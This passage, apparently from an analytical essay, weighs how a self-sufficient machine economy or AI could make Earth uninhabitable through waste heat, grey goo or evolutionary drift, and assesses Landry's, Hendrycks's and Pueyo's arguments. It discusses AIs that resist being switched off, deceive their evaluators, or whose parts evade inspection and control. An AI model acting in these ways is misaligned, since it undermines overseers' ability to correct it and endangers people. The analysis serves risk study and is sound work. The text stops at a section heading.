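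The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, and the calculated maximum that a steamy atmosphere can radiate is 280 to 310. The gap is 40 to 70 watts per square metre, or 20,000 to 36,000 TW over the whole planet, and heat from any source counts towards it. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) applies the same reasoning to planets that their stars' gravity squeezes and heats from within. Starlight and internal heat together can push such a planet past the limit even when starlight alone would not.

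Three-dimensional climate models give a somewhat different threshold because they include winds and clouds. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) increased the sunlight in such a model from today's average of 341 watts per square metre and found no stable climate above about 375. Dry regions in the subtropics delayed the runaway by letting extra heat escape. Clouds made the warming worse, contrary to what earlier researchers had expected. In *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023) simulated the runaway itself, which began at 375 with roughly today's carbon dioxide and at 400 with none.

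An increase from 341 to 375 is 10%. Waste heat would reach 10% of absorbed sunlight, about 12,200 TW, after just over nine doublings.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power | Doublings from 20 TW | Warming before feedbacks | Time at 2% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,220 TW | 5.9 | 0.6 °C | about 210 years |
| 10% (runaway in the 3D models) | 12,200 TW | 9.3 | 6 °C | about 320 years |
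| 17.5% (runaway at 282 watts per square metre) | 21,400 TW | 10.1 | 10 °C | about 350 years |
| 100% | 122,000 TW | 12.6 | 48 °C | about 440 years |

From the second row on, the warming column shows only what the simple formula gives. In a real runaway the temperature would keep climbing.

These models disagree more than the table might suggest. *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds* (2018) lists published thresholds from about 1,340 to 1,500 watts per square metre of direct sunlight, and the Earth already receives about 1,360. The lowest threshold is for an atmosphere of pure steam, which the Earth doesn't have. But it suggests that if the atmosphere had already filled with steam, the planet might stay hot after the machines switched off.

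On this scale, heat that is deadly to mammals and heat that starts a runaway are less than one doubling apart, but their consequences would arrive at very different times. At 12,200 TW, warming the whole ocean by one degree would take about 15 years even if none of the extra heat escaped. If waste heat matched all absorbed sunlight, evaporating the ocean would take about a thousand years. To boil the seas within a decade, somewhat as in the Sable story, machines would have to produce around 90 times the heat that the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

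#### Which power sources could do it

Coal, fission and fusion add heat to Earth's surface. Most of the sunlight that hits a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway, and turning it into electricity only moves the heat to wherever the machines are. A panel adds heat to the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add at most 30% as much heat as other sources of the same power, because the Earth reflects 30% of its sunlight. This limit is probably too high for panels on the ground, since most of the reflection comes from the clouds and air above them. The surface reflects only about 23 watts per square metre, so covering all land and sea with black panels would bring the planet close to the 10% threshold, but probably not far past it. Real panels are less efficient than the ideal ones in this calculation.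 A panel that covers bright desert sand and turns a fifth of the light into electricity can add more heat than electricity, though still less than a fission plant, which gives off about three units of heat for each unit of electricity.

Fossil fuels would run out too soon to cause a runaway through waste heat. On Freitas's estimate of the world's coal, burning it at 12,200 TW would use it up in about a year. The heavy hydrogen in seawater, which could fuel fusion, holds thousands of times the energy needed to evaporate the sea. Such a runaway therefore almost requires fusion, or mirrors in space that send extra sunlight to the ground.

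#### What depends on growth

The thresholds in watts come from physics, though the physics is uncertain, and the dates for reaching them depend on an assumption about growth. Balbi and Lingam assume that energy use grows by a fixed percentage each year, and find that at 1% a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable in less than a thousand years. The growth rate affects the date much more than the exact threshold does. If the true threshold were twice as high, reaching it would take only one more doubling, or 35 years at 2% growth. If machines' energy use doubled every year, it would rise from 20 TW to the lower threshold in about nine years, and without growth it would never get there.

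Physics does not require growth to continue. Balbi and Lingam mention levelling off, shading the planet and moving industry into space as alternatives. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) describe ten scenarios for the next thousand years, only one of which has rapid growth. This is little evidence of how likely rapid growth is, because they built the scenarios to cover a range of possibilities and left out futures in which humans are extinct. Machines would also have an engineering reason to slow down, since chips are harder to cool in hot surroundings. The argument that heat from machine growth would make Earth uninhabitable is strongest if machines compete with one another, because any machine that limited its growth would fall behind the rest.

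### Changes to air and water

It takes far less industry to warm the planet with greenhouse gases than with waste heat. By the figures Balbi and Lingam cite, the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, while all human energy use releases 0.04. A machine economy that burned fossil fuels would therefore overheat the Earth with greenhouse gases long before its waste heat mattered. The industrial gases in RAND's extinction study trap heat even more strongly than those from burning fossil fuels.

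The climate scientist James Hansen wrote in 2009 that burning all the oil, gas and coal might well start a runaway greenhouse, and that burning the tar sands and tar shale too would make it a "dead certainty". Goldblatt and Watson, however, think carbon dioxide alone probably couldn't start a full runaway, even in principle. Adding it makes the surface hotter, but as long as the Earth absorbs less heat than a steamy atmosphere can radiate, the planet's temperature should settle at a new level. Still, scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly, so they can't completely rule out a runaway, or at least a jump to a much hotter climate than today's. Even without a full runaway, a planet can be far too hot for people and still have oceans.

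Greenhouse gases would add to the warming from waste heat. In simulations by Chaverot and colleagues, a modest amount of carbon dioxide made the planet about 20 degrees hotter under the same sunlight and lowered the runaway threshold. A machine economy that emitted such gases could therefore reach the threshold in fewer doublings than the table gives.

Machines are much less likely to make Earth uninhabitable by using up the oxygen. Freitas calculates that burning all the living matter on Earth would consume only 0.5% of the oxygen. Large-scale industry could instead poison the air, or fill rivers and coastal seas with acid and metals. The harm would depend on which chemicals the machines released, so no single threshold applies. Such pollution could wipe out whole groups of animals and plants, but some microbes already live in acid mine drainage and might survive.

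### Living things as raw material

In Critch and Tsimerman's harvest scenario, machines take the biosphere apart for building material and fuel. Freitas's figures allow an estimate of what the machines would gain.

Freitas puts the carbon in living things at 1.1 trillion tonnes, though more recent estimates are about half that. The sea holds about 35 times as much in dissolved form, and carbonate rocks such as limestone hold about 9,000 times as much. Burning the entire biosphere would release only about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in nine or ten days. The biosphere's main advantage is that it supplies carbon and energy in the same place, whereas limestone supplies no energy. That would help small machines that had to find their own materials and fuel, but it would matter much less to an economy with reactors and quarries. Slow harvesting would also have to outpace regrowth,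 which he thinks would require removing between 0.4 and 10% of all living matter each year.

In the best-known scenario of this kind, "grey goo", microscopic robots turn living things into copies of themselves. In 1986 Drexler warned that they might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Freitas investigated what would limit such robots.

He estimated that the simplest such robot would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. A single robot's descendants could convert the whole biosphere in about two hours if nothing slowed them. But if they drifted on the wind from one place, they would take about a month to spread around the world. Living things also contain a much smaller proportion of sulphur than the robot designs of the time, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

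Heat is the most important limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of robots would release about 100 megajoules, several times what a kilogram of wood gives off when it burns. Half of any exponential conversion happens in the last doubling, so the heat peaks at the end. If the last doubling took 12 days, the Earth's surface, including the robots' food supply, would reach the boiling point of water. To keep the warming to about 4 degrees, the robots would need about 20 months to complete the conversion.

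During those 20 months the robots would release roughly 10,000 TW, not far below the lower runaway threshold. But they would run out of food before releasing enough heat to warm the oceans by an average of a tenth of a degree.

The 100-megajoule figure is the weakest number here. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. The last doubling could then take about a quarter of an hour without producing enough heat to boil anything. Freitas knew of no design that came close, and noted that even after a very long evolution, plants still use about 38 megajoules to fix each kilogram of carbon.

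Freitas found his result reassuring because satellites could detect the heat and 20 months would be long enough to mount a defence. That is reassuring about an accident that happens while people are still in control. If an AI had already disarmed its opponents, nobody would be left to respond, and the heat would only limit how fast the machines could multiply.

Drexler (2004) later called the scenario an "obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He writes that runaway replicators are physically possible, but nobody has a reason to build them because a desktop factory with tiny working parts would do the same manufacturing more simply. He thought the main danger was what people might deliberately do with such technology. University of Toronto Magazine reports that Drexler and his co-author Chris Phoenix also argued that natural chemicals vary too much for one machine to feed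 on everything. Fungi and bacteria break down almost anything that dies, but it takes many specialised species. This suggests that an omnivorous robot would be very hard to build, but not impossible.

Drexler's point about factories applies to an AI as much as to people. A superintelligence that wanted more machines could probably build them faster with mines and factories than with robots that consumed forests. Living things would then be in more danger from the space the factories took up and the heat they gave off than from being consumed for their carbon.

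### Killing everything

Large animals are the easiest part of the biosphere to destroy. They need food every day, they breed slowly, and few can survive long at body temperatures much above 40 °C. Hardly any animals or plants can live permanently above about 50 °C, though many microbes can.

The microbe *Methanopyrus kandleri* multiplies at 122 °C, the highest temperature recorded for growth. *The Adaptability of Life on Earth and the Diversity of Planetary Habitats* reports that another species survives at 130 °C, and that DNA breaks down in water above about 150 °C. *Biotechnological Potential of Extremophiles* also gives 122 °C as the observed limit for life and about 150 °C as the theoretical one. Sterilising the planet with heat would therefore require raising every damp place on it above 122 °C, and above about 150 °C to be sure.

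Heat-loving microbes also live in places that aren't hot. *Surface sediment microbial communities remain viable, culturable, and metabolically active* reports that when ordinary surface mud was gradually heated, bacteria that had been dormant in it stayed viable up to at least 90 °C. As the Earth warmed, such species might flourish for a while at the expense of all others.

The organisms hardest to reach live underground. Beulig, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid metabolism fosters microbial survival in the deep, hot subseafloor biosphere*, studied sediment drilled from as deep as 1.2 kilometres below the seabed off Japan, where it had been as hot as 120 °C. Using radioactive tracers, they found that microbes in the deep layers were still active, though there were fewer than 500 cells per cubic centimetre. The cells seemed to spend most of their energy repairing heat damage. They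 fed on long-buried organic matter that the heat was breaking down into simpler chemicals.

Such microbes would be largely unaffected if machines covered the land or blocked out the Sun. Others live in sediments more than 100 million years old, and researchers have found life about 2.5 kilometres below the seabed. Pressure is unlikely to stop microbes at these depths. *Origin of Short-Chain Organic Acids in Serpentinite Mud Volcanoes* cites experiments showing that *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can quickly evolve to survive more than 10,000 times atmospheric pressure. Temperature is the more likely limit. Beulig and colleagues note that it typically rises by about 30 °C per kilometre of depth. At that rate, if rock is 15 °C at the surface, it reaches 122 °C at about 3.6 kilometres, so the layer that might hold life is several kilometres thick.

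Rock also conducts heat so slowly that heat takes roughly 30,000 years to travel through a kilometre of it, and the time grows with the square of the depth. If machines held the whole surface at 200 °C, about 50,000 years would pass before the coolest part of that layer reached 122 °C. Hot water moving through cracks could speed this up in places, but would leave cooler pockets elsewhere. If a runaway greenhouse ended after a few thousand years, perhaps because the machines had broken down, some life would probably survive underground.

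Instead of waiting, the machines could dig. The top 3.6 kilometres of the Earth weigh about five million trillion tonnes, some 4.5 million times as much as everything people have ever built. Machines that already weighed as much as those human-made things would need another 22 doublings to turn all the rock into machinery. But killing every human might take no more than the first few doublings, if the machines took the farmland or polluted the air.

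## The argument that machine evolution would displace life without intending to

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, thinks that machines that sustain themselves will slowly evolve towards expansion, whatever goals they start with, and will kill people and other life without intending to. A machine economy would have to keep growing for a long time to make the Earth uninhabitable, but Landry thinks even a cautious AI couldn't choose to stop well before then. The argument is called *substrate-needs convergence*. A substrate is the physical material a thing is made of, which is mostly silicon and metal for machines and mostly water and carbon compounds for living things.

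Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser who regards Landry as a mentor, has done the most to explain the argument. Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023) concludes that all humans would die. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen's summary of a dialogue by Landry, predicts the end of all carbon-based life on the planet. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which introduces a series of posts on the subject, a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with life is impossible even in principle.

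The argument covers only machinery that learns and makes and maintains its own parts without people. This would include a fully automated economy but not a chatbot that runs on human-built chips. The argument therefore assumes the second of the five claims, that machines have become self-sufficient.

### The steps of the argument

Will Petillo, in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), sets out the argument in nine steps. Some of them overlap, and six are enough to carry it:

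1. Machines that make and repair their own parts affect their surroundings in more ways than any controller can track.
2. Their software and hardware keep changing, and some changes will make parts behave in ways that favour growth more than anyone intended.
3. Changes that help parts last or multiply become more common, so their effects on the surroundings accumulate.
4. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
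5. Machine parts tolerate and need conditions unlike those that living things need.
6. The environment therefore drifts out of the range that life can bear.

Suppose copies of a program order spare parts for the pumps in thousands of automated factories. The copies have learned to order slightly different amounts, and some order a little too much. Their factories break down less often, so other factories adopt their settings. After many rounds, most factories hold enormous stocks, and the mines dig far more ore than before, although no machine planned to expand mining.

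In instrumental convergence, by contrast, the AI plans its expansion, as the prime-number machine plans its power stations. Ellen attributes this planned expansion to the AI's internal optimisation for explicit goals, and substrate-needs convergence to external selection for needs that no part of the system has to represent. An AI with good goals would not plan to take people's land, but if Landry is right, its parts would still evolve in ways that took it.

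Ellen's favourite analogy is *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host. Being far more capable than the parasite doesn't protect the rat.

### Whether machines would evolve

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires DNA: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three. Companies adapt models to different tasks, which provides variation. Engineers reuse designs and data even when they train a model from scratch, so new models resemble old ones. And some models attract more users and imitators than others. Web browsers already meet the conditions, and pumps and robots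 would too. Because the conditions are so easy to meet, we can't use them to predict much about what will evolve.

Whether machine evolution would displace life unintentionally depends on what selects the machines. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model to score better on an objective people choose, as the most salient selection pressure on today's leading systems. In a machine economy without people, selection would come partly from the AI's own controllers and partly from wear, breakdown and shortages.

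The Price equation, a general formula from evolutionary theory, splits the change in any average trait into two parts:

change in the average = effect of selection + effect of imperfect copying

Selection raises a trait if its carriers multiply faster than others. Copying errors can raise or lower it. If the trait is the rate of multiplication and copying is perfect, the average rate rises each generation by its variance (a measure of how much individuals differ) divided by the average. Suppose half of a group of machines make one copy each and the other half average 1.2 copies. The overall average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the average rises by about 0.009 in one generation. It keeps rising until the faster type has taken over.

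This matters for a popular objection to Landry, that computers can copy information almost perfectly. In the comments below *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen's shorter version of the argument, a critic suggests that an AI could use checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. Copies of the AI could also inspect one another and switch off any that were corrupted. A 256-bit checksum misses a random error about once in 10^77 times. If a hundred billion billion machines each made one damaged copy every second for ten billion years, the chance that even one would go undetected would be less than 1 in 10^39.

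So random copying errors in software can't drive the process. But perfect copying doesn't stop selection among variants that already exist, and it helps the faster type take over, as in the example of the two types of machine. The objection works only if all the machines start out identical in everything that affects how fast they multiply, and stay that way.

Ellen replies that error correction at the level of bits doesn't extend to higher levels, such as a neural network's mistakes or the interactions between automated factories. This reply is good but limited. A checksum can confirm that a program hasn't changed, but not that the program will behave the same way in new surroundings, and machines that learn change their own programs on purpose. However, the reply is in tension with Ellen's claim that machine life would spread quickly because its parts are standardised, since more standardised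 parts leave less variation for selection to act on.

#### When AIs design their successors

Biological mutations are small and random, whereas an AI could completely redesign its successor. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this as a tree of possible programs in which each program designs the next and never returns to an earlier one. People decide how much computing power each line of descent gets, and that allocation is the program's fitness.

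Harris proves that fitness need not rise in this model. The simplest example is a single chain in which every AI designs a slightly worse successor. Fitness converges on the highest reachable level if it has an upper bound and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, roughly one whose descendants stay just like it. Without locking, a successful design can disappear because its successors differ from it.

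This result counts against Landry's claim that the outcome is inevitable, since self-design alone doesn't lead to growth. But a machine economy that copied its best designs exactly would nearly meet the locking condition, so exact copying, meant to guard against corrupted software, would also preserve any variant that grew fast. Harris assumes that people control the computing power, which stops being true at about the point where Landry's argument begins. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and the possibility that AIs adapt their designs to what others do.

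*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) examines another difference between machines and animals. Machines can pass on what they learn during their lives, as the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly thought animals did. This could speed up evolution in any direction, including towards restraint if the machines learned restraint. The same paper records a debate in 2026 over whether AI evolution will stay under human direction.

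### How much control would be enough

The argument depends most on its fourth step, that stopping this evolution would take more control than any system can have. Ellen and Petillo both call this step the main point of disagreement. If it is false, the machines can detect and remove harmful variants, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

Ellen describes control as a loop in which a controller has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate the consequences, compare them with its aims, and correct the difference. Each stage misses something, and the losses multiply. If each of the five stages captured 90% of what mattered, the whole loop would capture 59%. But a controller can do its job without capturing everything, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room warm without tracking the air molecules.

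A small model makes the comparison between necessary and possible control more exact. Suppose that a "greedy" variant multiplies faster than ordinary machines by a proportion *s* in each generation, and that inspectors find and remove a share *d* of the greedy machines. The ratio of greedy to ordinary machines then changes each generation by a factor of

(1 + s) × (1 − d)

The greedy variant spreads if this is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

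| Advantage of the greedy variant | Generations to grow from one in a million to half, with no inspection | Share that inspectors must remove in each generation to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,400 | about 1% |
| 10% | about 145 | about 9% |
| 50% | about 34 | about 33% |

Even imperfect inspectors can keep greedy variants from accumulating as new ones appear. In the model, if one new machine in a million turns out greedy, with an advantage of 10%, and inspectors remove half of the greedy machines in each generation, their share levels off at about two in a million. This illustrates an objection that a reader put to Petillo, that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and cancelling small errors before they grow.

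Ellen has a serious objection to the model's assumption that *d* stays the same. Inspectors remove the variants they can detect, which leaves the others to multiply. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics in much the same way. Redwood Research has published a related hypothesis that enough successive modifications can erode an AI's alignment even if its developers select for alignment, because their tests are fixed and unreliable. The researcher who proposed it doesn't think it always holds.

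However, a variant's effects are harder to hide than its code. If an economy is heating the planet or clearing its forests, satellites can measure the changes. A controller could monitor temperature, oxygen levels and forest area, and cut back all industry when they drifted, without knowing which of a billion parts was responsible. Slow, subtle poisons would be harder to catch, but selection would also be less likely to favour the variants that produced them, unless those variants also had some advantage in growth.

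Petillo's *Lenses of Control* answers that the most dangerous variants are those powerful enough to override the controller or change its aims. It adds that aircraft engineers are good at preventing crashes but have made comparatively little effort to control what jets do to society, and that some of those effects shape later aircraft. On this view, the success of safety engineering is little evidence about side effects that nobody was trying to manage. That is fair about today's engineers, but an AI built to keep the Earth habitable would be trying to manage such effects, and the part of it that set the limits might be small and simple enough to copy exactly and check often.

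#### Chaos, aircraft doors and the missing proof

Petillo offers an intuition rather than a proof. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because its molecules' motions average out, but the paths of three bodies orbiting one another are hard to predict far ahead because tiny errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI can't foresee the effects of its own actions.

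That is a limit on prediction, and control can succeed even when prediction fails. The James Webb Space Telescope orbits near a point in space where small errors in its path would grow until it drifted away. Its operators keep it in place with short engine burns every few weeks. Their forecast only has to be accurate until the next correction, not for the next ten years. But a telescope's position is much easier to define and measure than the health of a biosphere.

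A defender of Landry's argument, replying to Petillo's readers, points to the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024. Small oversights had combined into a large failure, even though two earlier fatal crashes had led to tighter controls. But the aircraft landed safely, regulators grounded others of the same type, and inspectors found and fixed loose bolts. The incident is evidence that controllers miss things, though not that their mistakes accumulate until the whole system fails.

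Petillo calls a proof of the fourth step "beyond the scope" of an article that aims only to make the argument plausible. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen asked whether people would recognise a proof in unfamiliar notation, and conceded that this answer would sound unsatisfying. Mathematicians sometimes need years to accept a strange new proof, but they need to see it first. The published explanations establish that control has limits, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that the control available is too little to keep a machine economy from displacing life.

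### Whether machines need a dead planet

The fifth step, about incompatible needs, gets less attention, and Petillo treats it as uncontroversial. Ellen gives the example of silicon, which factories must heat to above 1,400 °C to melt, while finished chips run best in the cold. Humans can't survive either extreme, but factories near towns have melted silicon for decades because furnaces contain the heat. Ellen concedes that machines could control temperature and pressure locally and calls the example misleading for that reason. Ellen thinks the real danger comes from innumerable other conditions that no controller could track, but the argument would be much stronger with a few examples of them.

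Machines could tolerate many conditions that would kill people, but that does not mean they would need those conditions. Dry air without oxygen would suit the robots of Kelleam's "Rust", for instance, but painting the robots would protect them with far less effort than changing the atmosphere. Selection also favors only machines that do better than their rivals. A machine that spent energy on removing oxygen would help every other machine on the planet equally, and would fall behind those that spent the energy on copying themselves. Selection is therefore unlikely to produce machines that remake the planet for the benefit of machines in general. It could easily produce machines that ruin the planet with waste, including waste heat that harms the machines too.

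Something similar has happened before. More than two billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, a waste product that was poisonous to much of the life of the time. The change took many millions of years, and organisms that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud, deep rock and the human gut. This precedent supports the idea that one kind of life can displace another by accident, but not the claim that nothing would survive.

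Petillo considers whether the argument would also prove that humans must destroy the biosphere, since people too cause side effects they can't foresee, and competition rewards growth. Petillo answers that people depend on the living world, so damaging it eventually hurts them and gives them a reason to stop, whereas machines would not depend on it. Machine growth would therefore lack one important limit, though goals, laws and central planning might still restrain it.

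### Rivals, other planets and time

Natural selection requires competitors, which a single dominant AI might not have, but Ellen and Petillo argue that its parts would compete with one another, as cells do in a body with cancer. Whales have far more cells than people and don't appear to get proportionally more cancer, so defences can keep pace with size. But whales evolved their defences over a long history in which many animals without them died. A planet-wide AI would have to design its defences in advance, because it would have no second planet on which to learn from failure.

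Ellen adds that evolution would remove safety systems because they would slow the machines' growth, just as it would remove an immune system that attacked useful gut bacteria. This argument requires several competing AIs. A body with a wasteful immune system loses out to other bodies, but a lone AI that uses a tenth of its resources on safety has no competitors. A single AI is therefore more likely to keep its safety systems than competing AIs are, unless its parts escape its control.

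Another critic wondered why machines would wreck the Earth when they had the rest of the solar system. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Some machines might leave, but others would stay because the Earth already has the mines and factories they need. But a coordinated machine civilisation, unlike an invasive species, might be able to enforce a collective decision to leave. Ellen's reply works only if central control has already failed, so it doesn't independently support the idea that control must fail.

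The timescale is the least certain part of the argument. Petillo denies one reader's suspicion that the argument relies on infinite time, in which anything possible eventually happens. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen treats the long term as infinite in theory and as decades to centuries in practice, and cites Landry's estimate that selection among machine parts would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. The reasons are that machines would start with ready-made functions, share code quickly, reproduce their parts in days to months, and have much more to gain from changing the Earth than living things do.

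These are reasons to expect machine evolution to be faster than biological evolution, but they don't yield a figure of 500 years. In the small model above, with one generation a year and no inspection, a greedy variant would need an advantage of about 3% to grow from one in a million to half of all machines in that time. That isn't absurd, but nobody has measured the advantage, and the damage would take further time. 500 years looks far too short for every living thing to go extinct, because heat from a scorched surface would still be far from the deepest microbes.

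A slow process would also leave time to respond. Critics of Landry's argument suggest that an AI that cared about people and understood the danger could shut itself down, rebuild itself from biological materials, or move most of its machinery to other planets. Ellen objects that this assumes the AI's goals stay fixed, which is the point in dispute. But if the AI stayed aligned for just the first ten years, rather than all 500, it could use that time to remove the danger. It is unclear whether it would give up its own existence to do so.

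### Competition among companies and armies

Hendrycks applies evolution to a period when people are still building AI, and his argument relies on competition rather than on limits to people's ability to control AI. Companies and armies adopt whichever AI systems work best, give them broader goals and supervise them less, because rivals that insist on careful checks fall behind. An AI that obeys the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one that obeys "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second tends to win customers.

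Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish AI over many generations, meaning AI that spreads at the expense of others. Such an AI need not intend to be selfish, just as a lancet liver fluke has no such intention when it changes an ant's behaviour so that a sheep eats them both. An AI that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off, whether or not anyone designed it that way. A firm might keep such a system simply because removing it would interrupt the business.

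The evidence so far is mixed. Hendrycks observes that AI has become less transparent as it has become more capable, from the hand-written rules of the chess computer Deep Blue to today's neural networks. This shows that competition has led developers to give up one useful safety property for performance, but not that AI systems have become selfish, since a system can be hard to understand and still do what people ask.

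Buyers can also select for obedience. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in 2025 that selection by people with foresight is closer to domestication, such as breeding dogs to be friendly, than to evolution in the wild. They agreed that AIs that "went feral" and reproduced without supervision would be dangerous. But in Harris's model, if domesticated AIs can gain resources both by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge them, evolution selects for both. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined tasks, which an AI can't improve by winning over its judges.

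Hendrycks's conclusion is weaker than Landry's and easier to defend. He warns that people could lose control to AIs with little interest in human welfare, but his conclusion doesn't cover the fate of bacteria or forests. He also doesn't consider the result inevitable, because enough coordination among companies and countries could reduce the competition that drives the selection. Research on designing AI's motives and on stronger institutions could therefore work, whereas Landry's view implies that it would be pointless.

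### Firms that no longer pay anyone

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo reaches a similar result through economics. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines that engineers have solved the technical problem of giving AI the intended goals, and that governments leave markets almost entirely alone. Firms use superintelligent AI to make their decisions. The firms that grow fastest come to dominate, and growth depends mainly on the money they keep:

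retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

The right-hand side of the equation subtracts everything that goes to people. Wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to zero if machines replace them. The rich would be no safer than anyone else, because payments to human owners shrink as well. A firm that nobody owns, or that only other firms own, can reinvest that money. Suppose two automated firms start at equal size and each earn 20% a year on their capital, but one reinvests everything and the other pays half to human shareholders. After about 53 years, the first is 99 times as large as the second.

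Firms could still have customers, since they could sell to one another. Pueyo compares people who live on the profits of such firms to parasites that are less capable than their host. Parasites in nature usually survive by breeding in huge numbers, which human shareholders couldn't do.

Bostrom argued that even a tiny share of an enormous machine economy would make everyone rich. Pueyo objects that if food remains scarce and firms bid for the same land and energy, prices rise with the economy, so a tiny share of the income buys only a tiny share of the food. In Pueyo's market, nobody would feed the hungry because firms that gave money away would shrink relative to those that didn't. Critch and Tsimerman's starvation scenario lacks this explanation.

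Greater efficiency wouldn't protect the environment either. Firms that needed less energy for each product would use the savings to make more products, which economists call the rebound effect. Pueyo expects growth to meet new limits eventually, such as waste heat, but only after severe damage to ecosystems. Human labour might remain competitive for some jobs, though, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while many machines need scarce metals.

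The argument has a clearer mechanism than Landry's, but it assumes that the most obvious defence, government regulation, would fail. Governments already tax companies, and they could ban firms without human owners or reserve land for food and wildlife. Pueyo doubts that such rules would last, because countries compete for business and automated firms would influence voters and officials. These are reasons to expect pressure on the rules, but they do not prove that every government would give in. Pueyo's remedy is "degrowth", a deliberate move away from competition and expansion, which has to come before the economy depends too heavily on the machines to change course.

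## Whether machines would have reasons to spare humans and other life

Competition might push machines to displace living things, but a machine civilisation that controlled its own growth could leave them alone. Several writers have suggested reasons it might want to. Most of these reasons apply to only some living things, and often the machines could preserve much less than today's living world and still get what they wanted.

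| Possible reason | Would it protect people? | Would it protect other life? | The least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life keeps the Earth cool | No | Yes, mainly plants, algae and microbes | Enough of them to do the cooling, until machines can do it |
| Living things hold information | Only a sample | Only a sample | Records, frozen tissue and a few reserves |
| People are useful | Yes, while their work is worth more than their upkeep | Only what feeds the workers | A small workforce |
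| Earth is a tiny part of what machines could have | Not by itself | Not by itself | Nothing, because a low price is not a motive |
| AI cares a little about people | Yes | Only what people need or ask for | People in shelters, or working copies of their minds |
| Machines and life merge | Only if people are part of the result | Only the parts that machines use | Living components in a machine system |

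### Keeping the planet cool

James Lovelock is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from his book *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock (2020) predicts machines that design themselves and become millions of times more intelligent than people. He calls them cyborgs, although they contain no flesh. He expects no war with them because, "initially at least", they will need the whole organic world to keep the planet cool.

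The Sun has been getting brighter. According to the London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny*, Lovelock puts the increase at 20% over 3.5 billion years, enough to have heated the Earth's surface to 50 °C without life. Life prevented this largely by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Tiny sea creatures built shells from it, which piled up as chalk and limestone. In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock warns that if the Earth's average temperature rose from today's 15 °C to 47 °C, water vapour would trap so much heat that the warming would be irreversible, and even silicon-based intelligence would face an impossible environment.

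He gives no calculation for the 47 °C figure, and in climate models the threshold for a runaway greenhouse is the amount of heat a planet absorbs rather than a particular temperature. Machines would still have good reason to keep the planet from getting anywhere near that hot, but it is more doubtful that they would need living things to do it.

If every plant and microbe died, carbon dioxide from volcanoes would build up slowly. Volcanoes emit roughly 0.4 billion tonnes a year, and the air now holds about 3,300 billion, so doubling that amount would take about 8,000 years if nothing removed the gas. Rain would still remove some, because it dissolves rock even where nothing grows. The dead matter would be a more urgent problem. If all of it rotted, along with the carbon in the soil, the planet might warm by about 5 °C before the sea absorbed any of the extra gas. Machines could tolerate that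 warming, though it would be terrible for any survivors.

Machines could also block sunlight. By Lovelock's figure, the Sun brightens by 1% in about 175 million years. Offsetting that would take screens in space totalling about 1.3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Peru. Today's industry couldn't build them, but an economy that had already covered an area the size of France with solar panels probably could.

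In an interview with the NZ Herald, Lovelock compared a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which cools itself by evaporating water. But evaporation only moves heat from the leaves to the air, where it is released when the vapour condenses. The planet still has to radiate that heat into space.

The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that Lovelock expected the machines to use other kinds of climate engineering as well. Tom Chivers, reviewing the book for UnHerd, asks what would stop such powerful machines from getting rid of the inconveniently warm atmosphere or turning the whole Earth into processors. He also quotes Lovelock's expectation that "organic Gaia will probably die" eventually and be replaced by an electronic ecosystem. So even by Lovelock's account, the machines would spare organic life only for a time.

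The climate argument is even weaker as a reason to spare people, because algae and forests take up carbon dioxide, whereas people mostly add it. Lovelock imagines machines exhibiting live humans as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants, but the critic Meehan Crist points out in the London Review of Books that it isn't clear the climate needs humans at all. A machine that accepted the argument might preserve the rainforest but shut down cities.

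### Keeping a living library

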